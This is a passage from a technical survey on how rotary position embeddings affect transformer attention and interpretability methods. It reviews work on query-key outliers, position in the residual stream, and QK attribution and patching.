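Bento describes $\rho$ as a measure of capacity. If $\rho$ is exactly 0, the head's scores can't depend on position at any of the sampled offsets, whatever the input. A high $\rho$ shows only that the scores could depend on position. The head may still ignore position on a particular text, for example if the stream vectors have only small components along the directions that its fast pairs read. A low $\rho$ doesn't identify an induction head, because any head that matches content over long distances would have one. The ratio also can't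 show that an earlier head supplies the information an induction head needs.

Bento used $\rho$ to decide which heads of Mistral-7B should receive YaRN, which slows some rotations to extend the context. With a factor of 4, rescaling all heads raised perplexity on 4,096-token texts from 5.44 to 162.96, while rescaling only the half with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 130.34. On 512-token texts, perplexity was 7.63 without rescaling, 19.37 with all heads rescaled and 12.92 with only that half rescaled.

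These results don't show that selecting heads by $\rho$ picks the right ones. Changing any half of the heads would probably do less harm than changing all of them, and Bento reports no run with a random half. Both text lengths are also within Mistral-7B's original context, where the model performs best without rescaling.

### Outliers in queries and keys

In many rotary models, a few coordinates of the queries and keys are far larger than the rest, and they appear at similar places in different heads. These coordinates are distinct from the massive activations in the residual stream, which occur at a few tokens. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) explains where they appear in the queries and keys and what they do.

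He averaged each head's queries and keys over all positions before rotation. If the average key is ahead of the average query by an angle $\delta$, the pair contributes in proportion to $\cos(\omega\Delta - \delta)$. Jonasson looked for pairs whose contribution stays below its starting value over the whole context length $L$. Such a pair lowers the scores of distant tokens relative to near ones. This requires two conditions:

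1. The pair must not complete a turn, or its contribution would return to the starting value. Hence $\omega < 2\pi/L$.
2. The contribution must fall at first, which requires $\delta$ to lie between $\pi$ and $2\pi$. It reaches its starting value again when $\omega\Delta = 2\delta - 2\pi$. For this to happen only beyond the context length, $\delta$ must exceed $\pi + \omega L/2$.

Jonasson checked both conditions on three models. In the table, a pair is an outlier if its average key has a length of at least 9.

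| Model | Share of pairs slow enough | Outliers | Outliers in slow pairs | Outliers that also meet the angle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 252 | 99% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 730 | 100% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 464 | 100% | 68% |

The frequency condition predicts the location of the outliers almost perfectly. The angle condition is less exact, but many of its misses are close, and lowering the required angle by 0.1 radians raises the last two figures to 94%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite shares each rotary key among 16 heads and the count includes every copy, so only 29 of its 464 outliers are distinct.

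The slow pair in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head also meets the condition, which requires the ordinary key to be at least 3.98 radians ahead of the query for a context of 8,192 tokens. The key is 4.06 radians ahead, so the pair's contribution would return to its starting value only after about 9,000 tokens, just beyond the length Gemma 7B was built for.

In a head of Phi-1 that attends mostly to the last few tokens, the largest outlier pair adds about −35 to the attention score before scaling. This value hardly changes over distances of up to 50 tokens, so the softmax cancels it. At greater distances, the head's faster pairs sometimes line up as they do for nearby tokens, and the outlier pair then lowers the total score. Without the outlier pair, the head would attend to some tokens hundreds of positions back.

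The same pair creates the head's attention sinks. In a text of more than 800 tokens, only two tokens, the end-of-text marker and the first newline, had keys whose dot product with the average query was positive in this pair. Together they received a large share of the attention.

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, studied how the same outliers affect performance on tasks. They call a coordinate massive if its size over a text is more than five times the average for its head. In rotary models, they found massive coordinates at similar places across heads in the queries and keys, but not in the values. GPT-2 and OPT, which use learned position embeddings, did not show this pattern.

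The axes within a pair are arbitrary, so any count based on single coordinates is partly arbitrary too. Rotating the queries and keys together by 45 degrees would change a pair's values from (10, 0) to about (7, 7) without changing any attention score. Jonasson measures the length of the whole pair, which stays the same under this rotation but still depends on how the pair's scale is divided between queries and keys.

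To test what the outliers do, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest coordinate of each query and key with an average value while the model read the prompt. Accuracy in percent, before and after:

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Finding a number hidden in filler text | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
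| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about celebrities | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values matter much more for understanding the prompt than for recalling facts from training. The effect is clearly large, but its explanation is less clear. Their control replaced the smallest coordinates, which changes the queries and keys far less and would be nearly harmless in any case. The 1.8% accuracy on film reviews, where guessing between positive and negative would give about 50%, suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. The factual questions are also short. If the slow pairs suppress distant tokens and keep attention on the sinks, as Jonasson found, damaging them could disrupt attention in general and do more harm in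 longer prompts.

A small experiment posted on a forum compared these outliers in Llama-2-7B and in a version altered by DroPE, a 2025 method that removes rotary embeddings from a trained model and then trains it further. The altered model had 39% fewer massive coordinates in its queries and 11% fewer in its keys, with no clear change in its values. Setting the massive coordinates to zero raised perplexity from 1.3 to about 1,500 in the original model and from 1.5 to 23 in the altered model.

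This suggests that the outliers arise during training with rotation, remain partly in the weights afterwards, and become less important once the rotation is gone. But the counts come from only ten texts, some of them from famous novels, and the experiment compared one pair of models. In a test with 20 hidden numbers, the altered model found 60% of them both with and without its massive coordinates, while the undamaged original found 100%. The altered model's score therefore stayed the same partly because the model was already weaker.

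### Frequencies learned for each head

If heads specialise in different frequencies, sharing one frequency table leaves many of their coordinates almost unused. Wang and colleagues found that heads in Llama 3 8B differ in how many coordinate pairs they rely on. Head 17 in layer 29 concentrates on one or two tokens however long the text is, and its scores depend on a few pairs. Head 13 in layer 0 spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens, and over more as the text grows, and it uses its pairs fairly evenly.

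AdaRoPE lets each head learn its own rotation frequencies and its own rule for sharpening attention in longer texts. Compared with standard rotary embeddings, it raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.91 percentage points across the four models. In the 430-million-parameter Llama-style model, it lowered the training loss from 2.692 to 2.663. With one learned set of frequencies shared by all heads, the loss was 2.685, and with separate frequencies but no learned sharpening, it was 2.683. Most of the gain thus depended on having both separate frequencies and learned sharpening.

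When each head learned its own frequencies, deeper layers had slower rotations on average, and each head's activity was spread more evenly over its pairs. The concentration in slow pairs seen in Gemma and Llama is therefore at least partly caused by the fixed frequency table. In a model with learned frequencies, pair 20 can rotate at different speeds in different heads, so an analyst could no longer compare heads by pair number and would need to load each head's frequencies before computing any offset-dependent QK matrix.

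## Where position appears in the residual stream

GPT-2 adds a different position vector at each position, so the word "cat" has different stream vectors at positions 5 and 500 before any layer runs. In a Llama-style model, both copies start with the same vector. Rotation acts only on queries and keys, so the copies can differ only after an attention layer writes different outputs to them.

### GPT-2's position vectors

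GPT-2's 1,024 position vectors lie along a smooth curve, roughly a helix. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that the curve lies mostly in a few directions. Over the first 512 positions of GPT-2 small, the strongest direction accounts for about half of the curve's squared size. The same rotation and small shift along the axis move each point on a helix to the next, so a head can learn to favour a fixed distance, as in the sinusoid example for GPT-2.

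Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that the vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 or so positions, and that their cosine similarity with token embeddings never exceeds 0.15. If $C$ is the typical length of a position vector, then

$$\|e + p\| \approx \sqrt{\|e\|^2 + C^2}$$

With a cosine of 0.15, this estimate is at most about 7% too low. The first LayerNorm's divisor therefore depends mainly on the token, so an analyst who accepts this error needs only 50,257 divisors instead of 51 million.

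In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used the position vectors to study the first attention layer of GPT-2 small from its weights. They split each attention score into the four token and position terms, plus two terms from the query bias, one for the source token and one for its position.

The token–token term showed which heads join word fragments. For the current token "iens", head 7 ranked " sap" first and "Al" second in the vocabulary, which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues then tested how well the term picked out the tokens that most often precede a given token in OpenWebText. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88, while head 1, which mostly matches a token with copies of itself, scored 0.40.

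The position terms favour nearby tokens. The query-bias term rises almost linearly with source position, so it is largest for the latest visible token, and the position–position term adds a wave that also peaks nearby. The sum of these terms predicted head 7's average attention from position 500 well, but failed for head 1, where the token–token term dominates.

The vector for the first position has a much higher variance than the rest. Its raw score is negative, so the larger LayerNorm divisor brings the score closer to zero and raises the first token's attention weight. Kamoda and colleagues propose that this is how GPT-2 creates its attention sink.

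They note that their split depends on additive position vectors, and suggest that attention to nearby tokens may be apparent from the design of rotary models. But rotation alone doesn't favour nearby tokens, so an analyst has to check each head for that preference. One would compute the token–token table at offset 1 to look for heads that join word fragments in the first layer of a Llama-style model.

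### What the causal mask adds

If a text repeats one token with no start marker, a standard rotary model would have identical residual stream vectors at all positions, whereas GPT-2's would already differ at the input to the first layer. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a non-degenerate rotary head gives uneven attention weights even on such constant input. But the value vectors are all identical, so any weighted average of them is the same vector. Every position therefore receives the same attention output and the same MLP output at every layer.

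A distinctive first token lets a head's output vary with position. Suppose a head attends uniformly, the first token's value is 1 in some direction, and all other values are 0 there. At position $n$, counting from 1, the head averages $n$ values and writes $1/n$ in that direction. The last column below shows a head that gives the first token 1,000 times the weight of any other token, roughly as Gemma 7B's apostrophe head does by default. The calculation assumes that this ratio doesn't change with distance.

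| Position $n$ | Output with uniform attention | Output with strong attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.910 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 8,000 | 0.0001 | 0.111 |

The uniform head separates early positions well, and the attention sink separates positions in the thousands. Later layers could combine these outputs into a position code.

In a real text, the other values aren't zero. If they vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the uniform head's output equals the first token's share at position 101 and exceeds it afterwards. In the sink head, the noise stays below 1% of the signal even at position 8,000. Trained sinks may write a weaker signal, though. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement in GPT-2 medium, where the first token's value vector is 19.4 times shorter than average.

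Heads with positional attention patterns also add position information to the residual stream. A previous-token head copies the start marker's value only to the position right after it, so its output identifies that position. A previous-token head in the next layer can pass this information one position further. A rotary head's output can also depend directly on absolute position if its attention to the first token changes with distance, because the offset from the first token is the absolute position.

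The mask also makes nearby positions resemble each other. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu et al., 2025) proves that the mask can create position-dependent attention scores without any learned parameters, and that these scores tend to favour nearby tokens. Running averages show why, since the averages at positions $m$ and $n$, with $m < n$, share $m$ tokens. If the values are independent with mean zero, the two averages have a correlation of $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 0.995 for positions 99 and 100, and 0.5 for positions 25 and 100. The correlation depends on the ratio of the positions, so a one-token step lowers it more early in a text than late.

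### Models without position encodings

Researchers first measured this effect in models without position encodings. Haviv and colleagues, in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), trained a probe, a small two-layer network that predicts a token's position (0 to 1,023) from its stream vector. The probe did no better than a random baseline at the first layer, but it could predict position within four layers. Position information faded in the final layers, as it did in the models with position encodings.

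The model doesn't have to learn to encode position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe recovered position from an untrained causal transformer with random input vectors, and did better with more layers. At later positions, a head averages over more vectors. The average of $n$ independent random vectors shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the head's output gets shorter relative to the embedding beside it in the stream. RMSNorm rescales both together, which preserves their ratio.

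In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed that a model with suitable weights could use the causal mask to encode absolute or relative position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tested this by training models on sequences with a positional bias at the beginning or the end. With a causal mask and no position encoding, models learned only the bias at the beginning. Models with rotary embeddings learned both, with or without the mask.

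So even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Stacked averages also favour early tokens. After one layer of uniform attention, the first token has a 1% share at position 100. After two it has 5.2%, because it also contributed to every average that the second layer combines, while token 100 itself has only 0.01%. (This leaves out the residual path.)

### Absolute position in trained rotary models

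In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) looked for absolute position in the attention scores of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each head, they fitted the scores with one free parameter per relative offset, then added the query and key positions as predictors. The gain in explained variance, $\Delta R^2$, would be zero if absolute position made no difference. It averaged between 0.01 and 0.02 over all heads and reached 0.24 in one Mistral-7B head. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average was about the same for random tokens as for Wikipedia text, so ordinary word order can't explain the effect.

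To find the source, they removed the causal mask from the trained models, so that every token could attend to the whole text. The results for Llama-3.2-3B, by query position counted from 0, were:

| Query position | $\Delta R^2$ with the mask | $\Delta R^2$ without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

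Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to the softmax, whose denominator sums over more tokens at later positions, and the rest to the residual stream. But they measured pre-softmax scores, which a head's own denominator can't affect. The denominator can only affect scores in later layers, by changing what the head writes to the stream. The mask therefore also acts through the stream, so the two sources aren't separate.

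The first token also complicates the experiment. For queries at positions 0 to 4, a third of the allowed query–key pairs use the start marker's key, which is unusual in most layers. This alone could produce a large $\Delta R^2$ at early positions. Removing the mask also lets the marker attend to later tokens, so its vector is no longer the same in every text. With the mask removed, replacing the marker's embedding with a random token's lowered $\Delta R^2$ in the first five positions by another 40%.

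The reported shares also conflict. In Llama-3.2-3B, the residual stream's share is 35% when calculated from averages over all heads, but between 50% and 70% in every layer. An overall share is a weighted average of the layers' shares, so these figures can't both describe the same measurements. The experiments give good evidence that absolute position affects scores in rotary models, but they don't reliably show how much of the effect comes from each source.

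### Position means and context

Song and Zhong split every stream vector at a given layer into four parts. For text $c$ and position $t$,

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\text{pos}_t$ is the mean at position $t$ over many texts minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the mean over one text minus $\mu$. They left out the first token of each text. Of their four pretrained models, only Llama 2 7B uses rotary embeddings. The relative norm below compares the position means with all centred stream vectors, each along its own strongest direction, so it isn't a share of the total variance. The values are averages over layers on OpenWebText.

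| Model | Position scheme | Relative norm of position means | Cosine between position and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT (no causal mask) | learned vectors | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM 560M | distance penalty | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In GPT-2, the relative norm stays above 0.97 through the first eight layers and falls to 0.075 after the last. In Llama 2, it is 0.038 before the first layer. A rotary model's stream contains no position information at that point, so this value probably reflects chance differences between the sampled texts. The norm rises to 0.146 after the first layer and then barely changes, while the position means come to lie almost along a single direction.

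Song and Zhong present position means as a common structure of transformers, but in Llama 2 these means may largely reflect the massive activations at delimiters, which persist through most layers in a nearly fixed direction. Suppose each text has one such delimiter, which has the same chance of occurring at each token until it appears, and appears 25 tokens in on average. Early positions would then have larger means in that direction, and the relative norm would be about 0.14. The match with the measured value may be a coincidence, but an analyst could test this explanation by recomputing the means without those tokens.

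Subtracting the mean at each position therefore removes different things in the two designs. In GPT-2 at layer 0, it removes the position vectors that the model added. In a rotary model, it removes whatever tends to occur at that position in the sampled texts, so the result depends on the texts. For example, Llama 2's relative norm is 0.07 on WikiText and 0.21 on GitHub code. The larger cosine in the last column also means that the subtraction removes more of the context part. Attention still receives position from the rotation afterwards.

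Subtracting each position's mean across texts needs an exception for the first position. If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's vector is always the same, so subtracting the mean leaves exactly zero. RMSNorm then returns zero, and in a model without key biases the marker's key is also zero, which would disrupt every head that uses the marker as an attention sink.

### Position probes

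A probe that finds position in GPT-2's early layers may only be detecting the position vectors added at the input. A rotary model adds no such vectors, so there the probe is detecting something the model has computed. Comparing layers can show where the model computes it. At layer 0 of a rotary model, the probe should fail on random text after the start marker, and any success on ordinary text must come from words that tend to appear at certain positions.

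An untrained copy of the model is a useful control for probes, since position can be readable even with random weights. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In Llama-3.2-1B, Ruscio and colleagues removed the single direction that best predicted position, and $\Delta R^2$ fell by only 3%. Switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%, but that is a much larger intervention, so the two results are hard to compare. Still, the small effect of removing the direction suggests that position is spread over many directions or that heads can read it elsewhere.

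What a probe shows also depends on the label it predicts. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes probes that predict an item's place in a list of 20 statements such as "the {Object} is in Box {Box}", applied in the middle layer of rotary models and of one model without position encodings. Objects appear in random order, so knowing the object doesn't help the probe guess its place. But items later in the list also come later in the text, so a probe could succeed by reading token position. Adding filler of random length between the items would separate place in the list from token position.

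### Positional kernels under rotation

With additive position vectors, an analyst can summarise a head's positional preference in one curve. Split the key at position $j$ into a fixed position part $P_j$ and a content part. The positional kernel is the attention pattern from the position part alone:

$$\text{kernel}_i(j) = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top P_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

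In GPT-2 small's first layer, some kernels concentrate on the last few tokens, some decay slowly and others are nearly uniform. Later layers have no exact split, but averaging the keys at each position over a few hundred texts gives an estimate of $P_j$ up to a constant vector, which the softmax cancels.

A rotary head has no such $P_j$, but one can still split the unrotated key into an average $\bar{k}$ and a remainder $c_j$:

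$$q_i^\top R(j-i)\,k_j = q_i^\top R(j-i)\,\bar{k} + q_i^\top R(j-i)\,c_j$$

The $\bar{k}$ term gives a kernel, but the content term still depends on the offset. For example, suppose the keys of two words give top scores of 4 and 8 after scaling in the one-pair previous-token head. Moving a word from two tokens back to one multiplies its exponentiated score by 6.3 for the first word and by 40 for the second. A kernel built from the average of the two keys predicts a factor of 16 for both.

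The kernel describes a head's scores well if the fast pairs of the keys are nearly the same for every token and the differences between tokens lie in the slow pairs. Query and key biases, as in Qwen2.5, can supply the part that is constant across tokens. To test a head, an analyst can fix one query and compute the scores of many source tokens at every offset. If the resulting curves differ only by a constant, one kernel describes them all, but if they differ in shape, each source token needs a separate kernel.

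To estimate the kernel by averaging in a rotary model, the analyst also has to average the keys after rotation and use the rotated query. Before rotation, the average keys are almost the same at every position after the first few, so a kernel computed from them would look flat even for a previous-token head.

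## Attributing and patching attention scores under rotation

A positional kernel summarises where a head tends to attend. To explain why the head attended to a particular token, an analyst can split that token's attention score into terms, each pairing one part of the query token's stream vector with one part of the source token's. The split is exact in a rotary model as long as it uses the actual offset between the two tokens.

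### One attention score as a list of feature pairs

Write the two stream vectors as sums, $x_i = \sum_a u_a$ on the query side and $x_j = \sum_b v_b$ on the key side. The parts can be the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. With an autoencoder, its bias and its reconstruction error each count as one more part. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fold the gains into $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and freeze the RMSNorm divisors $r_i$ and $r_j$ at their values in the run.
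2. Multiply every query-side part by $W_Q$ and every key-side part by $W_K$.
3. Insert the rotation for the offset $\Delta = i - j$.
4. Take the dot product of every query-side part with every key-side part, and sort the results by size.

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} \frac{u_a^\top W_Q^\top R(-\Delta)\, W_K\, v_b}{r_i\, r_j \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Query and key biases, as in Qwen2.5, add one part to the query and one to the key, and the RMSNorm divisors don't scale these parts. Models with QK-norm have two more divisors to freeze, one for the query and one for the key. Gemma 2 applies a soft cap to attention scores, so its terms add up to the score before the cap.

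The list of terms can be long. With 50 active features on each side, an autoencoder gives 52 parts per side and 2,704 terms. Splitting by component gives far more. The input to the 21st layer of Llama 3 8B has 661 parts, so one score has about 437,000 terms.

Suppose a head has four coordinates, grouped into a fast pair that turns 1 radian per token and a slow pair that turns 0.01 radians. The query token is a first name in a text about a family, and the source token is "Aunt". Both divisors are 1. The query's "first name" feature gives (2, 0) in the fast pair, and its "family topic" feature gives (2, 0) in the slow pair. On the key side, the "title" feature gives a vector of length 2 in the fast pair, 1 radian ahead of the query's vector, and (−0.5, 0) in the slow pair. The "relative" feature gives (2, 0) in the slow pair.

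| Query feature | Key feature | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first name | title | 1.08 | 2.00 | −1.98 |
| first name | relative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| family topic | title | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| family topic | relative | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Score | | 2.58 | 3.50 | −0.48 |

The first pair of features raises the score if "Aunt" stands directly before the name and lowers it if "Aunt" stands four tokens back. The plain QK matrix would give 1.08 at both distances, which is about half the correct value at offset 1 and has the wrong sign at offset 4. Amplifying the title feature would increase attention at offset 1 and reduce it at offset 4. This term changes less abruptly with distance in a head that spreads the match over several fast pairs. With the eight pairs of the earlier previous-token head, it would fall from 2.00 to about −0.5.

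A large term matters only if it differs between competing tokens. In GPT-2, once the position vectors have their own terms, two copies of "Aunt" with the same features and the same divisor get equal terms from those features, which cancel. In the rotary example, copies at offsets 1 and 4 differ by 3.98, and this difference comes entirely from the features "first name" and "title". A description such as "first names attend to titles" would fit both copies, so it wouldn't explain why the head prefers one of them. To explain a preference, an analyst has to compute each source's list of terms at its own offset and subtract one list from the other.

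### Feature attributions with one fixed matrix

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show that a model copied a word from an earlier token but not why it attended to that token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, called QK attributions. The paper also computes how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so an analyst knows which heads' scores to split.

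Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that moved information about "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier, other heads had copied "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token, and their scores came mostly from first-name features in the query and title features in the key. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key of "Sally" in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

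Kamath and colleagues' formula uses one fixed QK matrix, so it ignores rotation. They acknowledge in a footnote that rotary embeddings make the matrix depend on position, and say that the basic method extends to them. They also leave the role of position in the Aunt Sally example to future work. They point out that if a text contained several names with titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title. The feature lists can't explain that kind of preference without a positional offset.

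Anthropic hasn't published whether Haiku uses rotary embeddings, so outsiders can't tell how much the omission matters. The interventions are sound either way, because they alter features and then run the actual model. The omission is more likely to affect claims based on the QK matrix alone. The matrix's eigenvalues were mostly positive in heads that check whether a statement such as "a banana is yellow" is plausible, and mostly negative in heads that respond to implausible statements. In a rotary model, that result would hold only for offset 0 and nearby offsets where the rotation is small.

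In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built QK attributions into an interactive tool, with case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B. One head they studied responds to years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits into one token for the 1 and another for the remaining three digits. The head attends from the second token to the first, always one token back. The attributions paired the right features on individual examples but did not show that the head attends strongly only up to 1986. Luger and colleagues found that limit by changing the year in a fixed sentence.

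Another head attends to things that don't belong to the same set. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, one of which was foreign, the country token attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The query and key weights probably cause this. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities, whereas in the residual stream a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17.

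The case studies don't discuss rotation. The 98% figure doesn't depend on it, because it comes from the model's own attention. In a rotary model, the cosines would depend on it, because Luger and colleagues took the queries and keys from separate short sentences. If they took these vectors before rotation, the cosines would describe the longer test sentences only to the extent that the head relies on slowly rotating dimension pairs. The released code covers the display, and users write the server that connects it to their own model. For Gemma 3, which uses rotary embeddings, that server has to insert the rotation before it computes any feature pairs.

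Feature tables for Gemma 2 2B, posted on a forum, show which heads are most affected by leaving rotation out. Their author took about 16,000 autoencoder features from the residual stream after layer 12, multiplied each by the next norm's gain and by layer 13's query or key weights, and computed the dot product of every pair without running the model. In head 7, many of the largest values paired a feature with itself, so the head seems to match tokens with similar content. Head 0's values were much smaller, with a maximum of 0.10 compared with 0.33 for head 7.

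The feature tables ignored rotation, but a separate calculation included it. That calculation used the autoencoder's bias as a rough average residual stream vector and computed that vector's attention score with itself at different distances. By this measure, head 0 was mostly a previous-token head. Its feature table describes offset 0, so it is the least reliable of the tables, and its small values could partly reflect the wrong offset.

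### Contrastive covariances

Another way to find features is to compare the queries and keys themselves, without an autoencoder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a feature, collect keys that match the query in that feature and keys that don't, and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

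The singular vectors of this matrix give the directions that carry the feature in queries and in keys. The number of large singular values gives the feature's rank, which is how many dimensions it occupies.

Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, had a subspace of rank 1. They also wrote prompts that put nine objects in lettered boxes and asked where one object was. The subspace for an object's order in the list usually had rank 2 or 3, and the one for its identity had rank 9 or 10. Swapping both subspaces between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from the correct box to the other one, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

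The formulas contain no rotation, and the paper doesn't specify whether the queries and keys are taken before or after it. If they were taken before rotation, Lee and colleagues would be splitting the scores for offset 0 into features, not the model's own scores. If they were taken after, each split is exact, but $\Delta C$ averages over all the offsets in the prompts. A fast pair that turns 1 radian per token and matches perfectly at offset 1 has a match that averages −0.04 over offsets 1 to 6, while a pair that turns 0.01 radians per token keeps at least 99.8% of its match over the same range. The method would then mostly find features in slow pairs and overlook matches that depend on an exact distance.

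Rotated keys would also complicate the result about order. Boxes later in the list come later in the text, so their keys are rotated further. If all box keys share a component in one moderately slow pair, rotation alone could separate early boxes from late ones in two dimensions, close to the measured rank. Swapping the keys' components in that subspace would then exchange the boxes' positions instead of an order label the model had written to the residual stream. Repeating the analysis with pre-rotation keys would distinguish the two explanations.

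### Exact rotation with one matrix per head

ACC++ traces which earlier components caused a head to attend to a token, and it includes rotation exactly. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present it as an improvement on their earlier method, ACC, which needed a different QK matrix for different positions. ACC++ moves the rotation into the stream vectors. In the notation used here,

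$$\tilde x_i = W_Q^{+} R(i)\, W_Q\, x_i, \qquad \tilde x_j = W_K^{+} R(j)\, W_K\, x_j, \qquad \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \tilde x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, \tilde x_j$$

where $W_Q^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W_Q$, which turns a query back into a stream vector that would produce it. This works if neither weight matrix has redundant rows. Franco and colleagues checked a stricter numerical condition in all three of their models and found that every head satisfies it. One singular value decomposition per head is then enough for all positions.

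The method splits each component's output along the singular directions of the QK matrix and treats each pair of component and direction as a candidate signal. It estimates how much each signal raises the attention weight after the softmax, so the estimate accounts for competition between tokens. It then removes signals, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of a graph, and the method repeats the procedure from the components that wrote them.

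Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the task in which a model must name the recipient in a sentence with two names. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and an automatic judge tested whether the description fit texts that activate the signal better than it fit random texts. The first numerical column gives the average number of edges in graphs made with the older method.

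| Model | Coordinates rotated | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Signals with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | none | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | a quarter | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | all | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The attention scores are exact, but how they divide among singular directions depends on absolute position. Take the earlier two-coordinate head whose query and key matrices both double the first coordinate, so that its QK matrix has singular values 4 and 1. Suppose a token attends to itself with query and key both equal to (1, 0). At position 0, the whole score of 1 comes from the first singular direction. At a position where the rotation is a quarter turn, both vectors become (0, 1), and the same score of 1 comes entirely from the second direction. The same vector written by the same component would therefore count as a different signal at each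 of these positions.

This could affect the comparison between prompts, which Franco and colleagues base on the edges and singular directions that two circuits share. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two groups by the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's formed smaller groups by the wording of the sentence. Different wordings put the names at different positions, so some of the grouping in Pythia could come from the rotation rather than from a different mechanism. The share of describable signals also falls as the share of rotated coordinates rises, but the three models also differ in size and training, so we can't tell whether rotation is the cause.

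A simple test would renumber the positions of one prompt from 100 instead of 0. A rotary model's output stays the same, so any change in the signals would come from the method. The problem also has a simple remedy, which is to leave the query-side vector alone and rotate the key-side vector by the offset:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \big(W_K^{+} R(-\Delta)\, W_K\, x_j\big)$$

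This version needs the same single matrix and gives the same scores, but shifting both tokens by the same amount no longer changes the signals. They still change with the offset between the tokens, as they should.

### Patching before or after the rotation

Attribution estimates the effect of a change, while activation patching makes the change. In a rotary model, an experimenter can patch a key before or after the rotation. A key patched in before the rotation gets the angle of its new position, but one patched in afterward keeps the angle of its old position, so the head computes its attention score as if it were still there.

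Suppose the one-pair previous-token head has a query at position 10, and we move the key from position 7 to position 9. Inserting the key before the rotation gives a score of $\cos(1-1) = 1.00$, the highest possible. Inserting it after the rotation gives $\cos(3-1) = -0.42$, as if the key were still three tokens back. Patching before the rotation tests the token's content at the new position, while patching afterwards also carries over its old position. If the key comes from the same position in another prompt, the two methods give the same result.

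The same distinction applies to queries but not to values, which are not rotated. For keys, TransformerLens provides `hook_k` before the rotation and `hook_rot_k` after it. Many programs cache rotated keys during text generation, so an experiment that edits this cache patches after the rotation, whether or not the experimenter intended to. Steering is also easier before the rotation, because one vector added to every key has the same meaning at all positions. After the rotation, the vector would first have to be rotated separately for each token.

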